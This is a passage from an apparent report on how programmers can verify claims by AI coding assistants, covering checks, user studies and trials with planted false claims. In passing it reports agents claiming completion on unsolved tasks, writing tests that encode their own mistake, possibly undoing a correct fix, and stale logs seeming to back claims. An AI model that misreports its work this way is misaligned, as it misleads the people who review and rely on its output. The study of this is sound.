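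Habituation could weaken any of these signals. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation, and a highlight that is wrong six times in seven would produce many of them. The highlighting experiments could not detect habituation because no session lasted more than 90 minutes. A tool-maker could look for it by tracking each month how often programmers open, test or change marked code. A falling rate might mean that people have stopped noticing the marks or that the marks have become less accurate. To tell which, someone has to check a random sample of the marked lines that programmers left alone.

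## Choosing signals that help verify a claim

The most useful verification signals give programmers evidence that is quick to inspect and was not written by the assistant, such as the raw output of a test run. In experiments, programmers missed most of the errors that a basic check did not catch, and explanations of AI-written code did not help them judge it. A live display of a program's values looks promising, but the study of it had only 17 participants.

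### Matching checks to claims

Each type of false claim has a fairly cheap check that exposes many cases of it. The table lists them in rough order of cost for the invoice program, with guesses at the time each would take:

| Claim | Check | Cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Raw output of the test command | Seconds | Weak or skipped tests, or a run on older code |
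| "This package handles retries" | Package registry | Seconds | A malicious package under an invented name |
| "The client has a retry option" | Type checker | Seconds, once set up | A real option that does something else |
| "The library waits longer after each failure" | Linked passage in the documentation | A minute or two | Documentation that is wrong or covers another version |
| "Only the invoice page uses this function" | Search for every use of the function | A few minutes | Uses in other projects |
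| "The payment service is dropping connections" | Reproduced failure, with and without the suspected cause | Minutes to hours | A second cause with the same symptom |
| "A larger cache will make the report load quickly" | Trial with realistic data | Hours | Problems that appear only under real traffic |

A type checker compares each call in the code with the functions and options that a library declares. It doesn't run the code, so it can expose an invented function even inside a rarely used error handler. It is less useful for libraries that accept any option name.

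A link to the documentation helps only if it leads to the relevant passage for the installed version. The programmer still has to read the passage, because an assistant can attach a real link to a claim that the page doesn't support.

To test a diagnosis, the programmer needs to make the failure happen on demand. To check whether dropped connections cause the crash, they could build a fake payment service that drops some of them. If the program still crashes when the fake service keeps every connection open, dropped connections are not the whole explanation. A quick reproduction also makes it easier to test the fix. If the program crashed in one run out of five before the fix, an ineffective fix would have only about a 1% chance of producing 20 clean runs in a row. Those runs might take ten minutes and would be much stronger evidence than a single crash-free week.

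When a change needs several checks, it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least time per error found, which isn't always the quickest to run. A type check that runs in 10 seconds and exposes an error in 2% of changes averages 500 seconds per error. A test run that takes five minutes and exposes an error in 20% of changes averages 1,500 seconds per error, so the type check should come first. If the tests took one minute, they would average 300 seconds per error and should go first instead.

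A tool can run the quickest checks before the programmer sees the code. For test reports, it should show the command, how many tests passed, failed or were skipped, and the version of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends tying each result to the exact versions of the code and the checking tool, and to the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise, a genuine log from before the agent's last edit could appear to support a claim about the edited code.

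### Evidence the assistant did not produce

An agent's tests, explanations and summaries can all repeat the mistake in its code. Suppose the payment service reports amounts in cents, but the agent assumes they are in euros. It writes a function to add up invoices, and a test for that function:

```python
def total_in_euros(invoices):
    return sum(invoice["amount"] for invoice in invoices)

def test_total():
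    invoices = [{"amount": 12.50}, {"amount": 7.50}]
    assert total_in_euros(invoices) == 20.00
```

The test passes because the agent's made-up invoices are also in euros. For the same two invoices, the real service sends the amounts in cents, as 1250 and 750, so the function returns €2,000 instead of €20. If a colleague later corrects the function to divide by 100, the test will fail, and an agent that relies on the test may undo the correction.

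Rerunning the tests on a separate build server would expose a fabricated test report but not this error, because the test still contains the agent's assumption. The expected result has to come from somewhere else, such as a written requirement, a test that existed before the change or a saved response from the real service.

The agent's explanation would probably also contain the assumption, in a sentence such as "The function adds the amounts, which the service reports in euros." That sentence is useful because it states an assumption the programmer can check in the service's documentation, but it is not evidence that the code is right.

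Several pieces of evidence from one agent can look stronger than they are. Suppose its test, explanation and summary would each look fine for 30% of wrong changes. If their errors were independent, all three would look fine for only 2.7% of wrong changes, but if the errors all came from the same misreading, the figure would stay at 30%. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) makes a similar point about teams of agents. When agents share a model, a prompt or retrieved context, the reviewer can miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, so their agreement can give a false impression of reliability.

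An agent's own tests are still worth running. In Leith's record, Claude's tests exposed several errors before Claude committed the code. Such tests are good at catching code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but not at catching the agent's misunderstandings of what the code should do.

The fact that an agent has finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak describes an analysis of 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an external check found that only 44% of its attempts solved the task.

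### Errors behind a passing check

Programmers often miss an error when the available checks pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and in the other two had a defect that the checks did not catch, such as a mishandled edge case. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

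Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the gap overstates the extra time spent finding it.

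Many of the people who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. They tried generic examples that could not trigger the defect, or they saw evidence of it and misread it. A reminder to test the code would not have helped them much. A tool might do better by suggesting a specific input, such as an invoice with a refund, or by listing the requirements that no test covers.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants also fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing their results from the first half, compared with 28% before. That improvement may reflect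 practice as well as feedback.

The experiment had no group without the supplied checks, so it can't show whether the passing result made people careless. It does show that a tool shouldn't rely on programmers' confidence to decide when they need help. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect.

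### Displaying values as the program runs

Programmers may check code more effectively if they can see what it does without extra work. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them after every edit. Of the 17 participants, mostly students, eight had this display and nine had to run the code and add print statements to see the same values.

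In one task, participants chose among five AI suggestions for finding the most common pair of letters in a string. The program was supposed to break ties alphabetically, but none of the suggestions was fully correct. Three people without the display submitted a wrong solution that they thought was right. In another task, which involved a table of data, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. Nobody with the display failed in either way.

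The difference in each task could have been due to chance (p = 0.206). One person failed in both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with it. That difference is less likely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the calculation combines two kinds of failure and was made after the results were known. The study is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

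The display also seems to have helped people notice ties. Five of the eight people who had it discovered the problem with ties by seeing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. One of the people without it had relied on an incorrect comment in the AI's code that ties were resolved alphabetically.

The display reveals an error only if the input triggers it. If the sample string had contained no ties, every value would have looked right. The program also has to be complete enough to run, and Ferdowsi and colleagues used only small, self-contained tasks. A programmer would need saved responses or a fake payment service to use such a display on the invoice function.

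Test cases can make code easier to judge too. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers reported that evaluating AI-written code took less mental effort when the assistant used test cases to clarify what they wanted. For the invoices, the assistant could ask whether amounts of 1250 and 750 should give a total of €20 or €2,000. The programmer would then supply the expected result, making the test less dependent on the agent's assumptions. But the effort was self-reported, and people can feel less strain without catching more errors.

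### Explanations and prompts to think

An explanation gives the programmer another claim to check. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions. Plain-English comments did not detectably improve their accuracy, even when the comments described the assertion exactly. People spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one without a comment.

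Incomplete comments may have been worse than no comments. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference might be due to chance, but accuracy was clearly lower than with exact comments. Yet average confidence rose from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one.

The assertion that fooled the most people concerned a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised that it was wrong, although trying this example would have exposed the error. In a follow-up, ten developers described their thinking aloud, and most of their judgments that an assertion was wrong involved a counterexample.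 They usually looked for one only after something had made them suspicious, so a tool that proposed counterexamples for every assertion might help more than one that explained the assertions.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload, regardless of code size or experience. The paper's explanation is that programmers still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

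Cognitive forcing functions are interface prompts meant to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of decision-making outside programming, found that these prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. They helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them least.

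People often dislike these prompts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most also tended to be the most frustrating. The prompts also don't always work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. Making them write their own version first did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors, and they found it too much effort. The results may differ because choosing between answers takes less work than writing one. Most programming tasks are closer to writing than to choosing.

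The same paper recommends using these prompts only when the AI does not display high confidence. For a coding assistant, this rule would leave out confident false claims, where programmers most need a prompt. A safer rule would consider how much harm an error could do and whether independent evidence is available. If payment code has only the agent's own tests, for instance, the tool could ask the programmer before merging to type the totals they expect for two sample invoices, then compare them with the program's output. This takes perhaps half a minute and gives the programmer a test whose expected answers did not come from the agent.

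### Reviews written by AI

An AI reviewer can comment on a change before any colleague has time to look at it, but its comments can narrow what the human reviewer looks for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this in which 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, all containing faults planted by the researchers. The developers did a third of the reviews unaided. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT, then using GPT-4, and the rest from a review that identified every planted fault and that the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

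| Measure | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews did not help the developers find more of the planted faults, which were the most serious problems in the programs. The additional issues they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. Even the planted faults mostly made code harder to maintain rather than producing wrong results. The differences in time and confidence could have been due to chance, but even a complete review showed no sign of saving time, perhaps because the developers still had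 to check each comment.

The developers seem to have searched less widely when they started from ChatGPT's comments. ChatGPT had already identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers added few of their own. They commented on 484 different lines of code across the unaided reviews, compared with 371 across the reviews that began with ChatGPT's comments.

AI reviewers have since become much better at finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, which human reviewers had presumably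 missed. These figures do not account for false alarms.

The reviewing agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code. That code could not have been in their training data, and finding its bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. The agents also relied mostly on reading. Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, and some agents trusted misleading comments or descriptions of the change. AI reviewers therefore often reread the author's claims without testing them.

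Yang and colleagues tested agents working alone, so their results don't show whether a better AI reviewer still narrows a person's search. If it does, the review could miss many bugs that the person would otherwise have found. Suppose a person working alone would find 50% of bugs and an AI reviewer 72%. If they searched independently and their errors were unrelated, together they would find 86%. If the person only assessed the AI's comments, they would find at most 72%. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. They did not test this order, but a tool-maker could easily test it by hiding the AI's comments until then.

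### How programmers check and what they ask for

Surveys can show which checks people remember making and which evidence they want, but not which signals help them find errors. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers who program, most checking was informal:

| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
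| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Using a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, respondents mentioned only one check, running the code. If the error message disappears, the programmer knows that the change had some effect, but not that the assistant identified the right cause. A few respondents made stronger checks. One created two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them, which takes little time and gives evidence independent of the AI. The respondents were mostly ChatGPT users at American universities in 2025, so company teams with automated builds may check differently.

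In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of practitioners said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones. They also gave higher priority to inspecting the tests, running the code themselves and checking how it fits the rest of the project. The researchers recommend that review tools separate AI-generated claims from evidence that a person has validated, and show any remaining uncertainty.

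This is a sensible design. For the invoice function, the tool could mark the total as "tested by the agent only" until someone had compared it with a real response. But the survey measured what reviewers say they need, so the display might not improve detection. Preferences are a poor substitute for a test because people often dislike prompts that reduce over-reliance, and an incomplete explanation can make them more confident while making their judgment worse.

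### Testing a signal with planted false claims

A team can measure whether a signal helps by planting false claims among true ones and counting how many of the false ones people catch. In a hypothetical trial, programmers see 200 claims from a coding agent, 40 of them false, in the ordinary interface. They then see a comparable set of 200 with a new signal that shows whether independent evidence supports each claim. They decide which claims to check, and for simplicity, checking a false claim always exposes it.

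| Result | Ordinary interface | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught (of 40) | 16 (40%) | 26 (65%) |
| True claims checked needlessly (of 160) | 24 (15%) | 40 (25%) |
| Total checks | 40 | 66 |

The signal leads to 10 more catches and 16 more needless checks. At three minutes a check, the 26 extra checks take 78 minutes, or 7.8 minutes per additional catch. If an uncaught false claim would waste an hour, the signal is well worth using.

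People would also catch more false claims if the signal just made them check more, so the team needs to know whether it directs them to the false ones. With the ordinary interface, programmers left 160 claims unchecked, and 24 of these were false. Checking 26 of them at random would catch about 4 more false claims, taking 20 minutes each. With the signal, programmers caught 10 more, which is clearly better than random checking.

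The cost depends heavily on how common false claims are. Let *q* be the share of claims that are false, *t* the time per check, *h* the increase in the share of false claims caught and *f* the increase in the share of true claims checked. Then

cost per additional catch = *t* × (1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/(*hq*)).

In the trial, *q* is 0.2, *h* is 0.25 and *f* is 0.1, which gives 7.8 minutes. If only 5% of claims are false in everyday work, the time rises to about 26 minutes. The signal would still be worthwhile for errors that waste an hour, but not for those that waste ten minutes. People may also check less when false claims are rare, so a team should confirm the result in ordinary use.

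Testing forty false claims per interface gives only a rough estimate. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the increase in the catch rate would run from about 4 to 46 percentage points, so each extra catch could take several times more effort than estimated. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so involving several programmers is better than giving one person more claims. Each programmer should use both interfaces in random order, with different claims in each, so that practice doesn't favour the one with the signal.

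The planted claims should resemble the false claims the team actually meets, and its error log is a good place to find examples. If every planted claim were an invented package name, a signal that looked up names in the registry would seem nearly perfect, even though it would not catch wrong diagnoses. Some of the planted errors should pass the existing tests, as the silent defects did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

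In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students a completion tool that occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line while they programmed, such as one that decreased a counter when the student needed to increase it. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this link is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong lines too.

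Accepting a wrong line was only weakly related to the final score, possibly because some students accepted suggestions quickly and found the errors by running the code. A trial should therefore count both the errors a programmer accepts along the way and those that remain when they declare the work finished.

The students did not know about the planted errors in advance, and a university ethics board had approved the deception. In a workplace, it is fairer to tell people that some claims will be false without revealing which ones. The warning will make them more alert, but it should do so with both interfaces. The team should run the trial on a copy of the project, so that no planted error reaches customers, and keep individual results out of performance reviews.

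The team should also measure time to detection, which runs from when a claim appears until the programmer identifies it as false. The average can mislead because it leaves out the claims nobody caught. Suppose programmers are shown 40 false claims. With the ordinary interface, they catch 16, after four minutes on average. With the signal, they catch the same 16 after an average of three minutes, and another 10, which are harder, after an average of ten. The overall average rises from 4 to 5.7 minutes, although the signal helped with all 26. The share of the 40 claims caught within five minutes and the share caught before merging would show the improvement.

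Time to detection also differs from the time people take to decide. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Melo proposes measuring how long developers need to reach an informed judgment about an AI's suggestion, and warns that very short times may indicate over-trust. A signal that speeds up decisions is an improvement only if programmers catch at least as many false claims as before.
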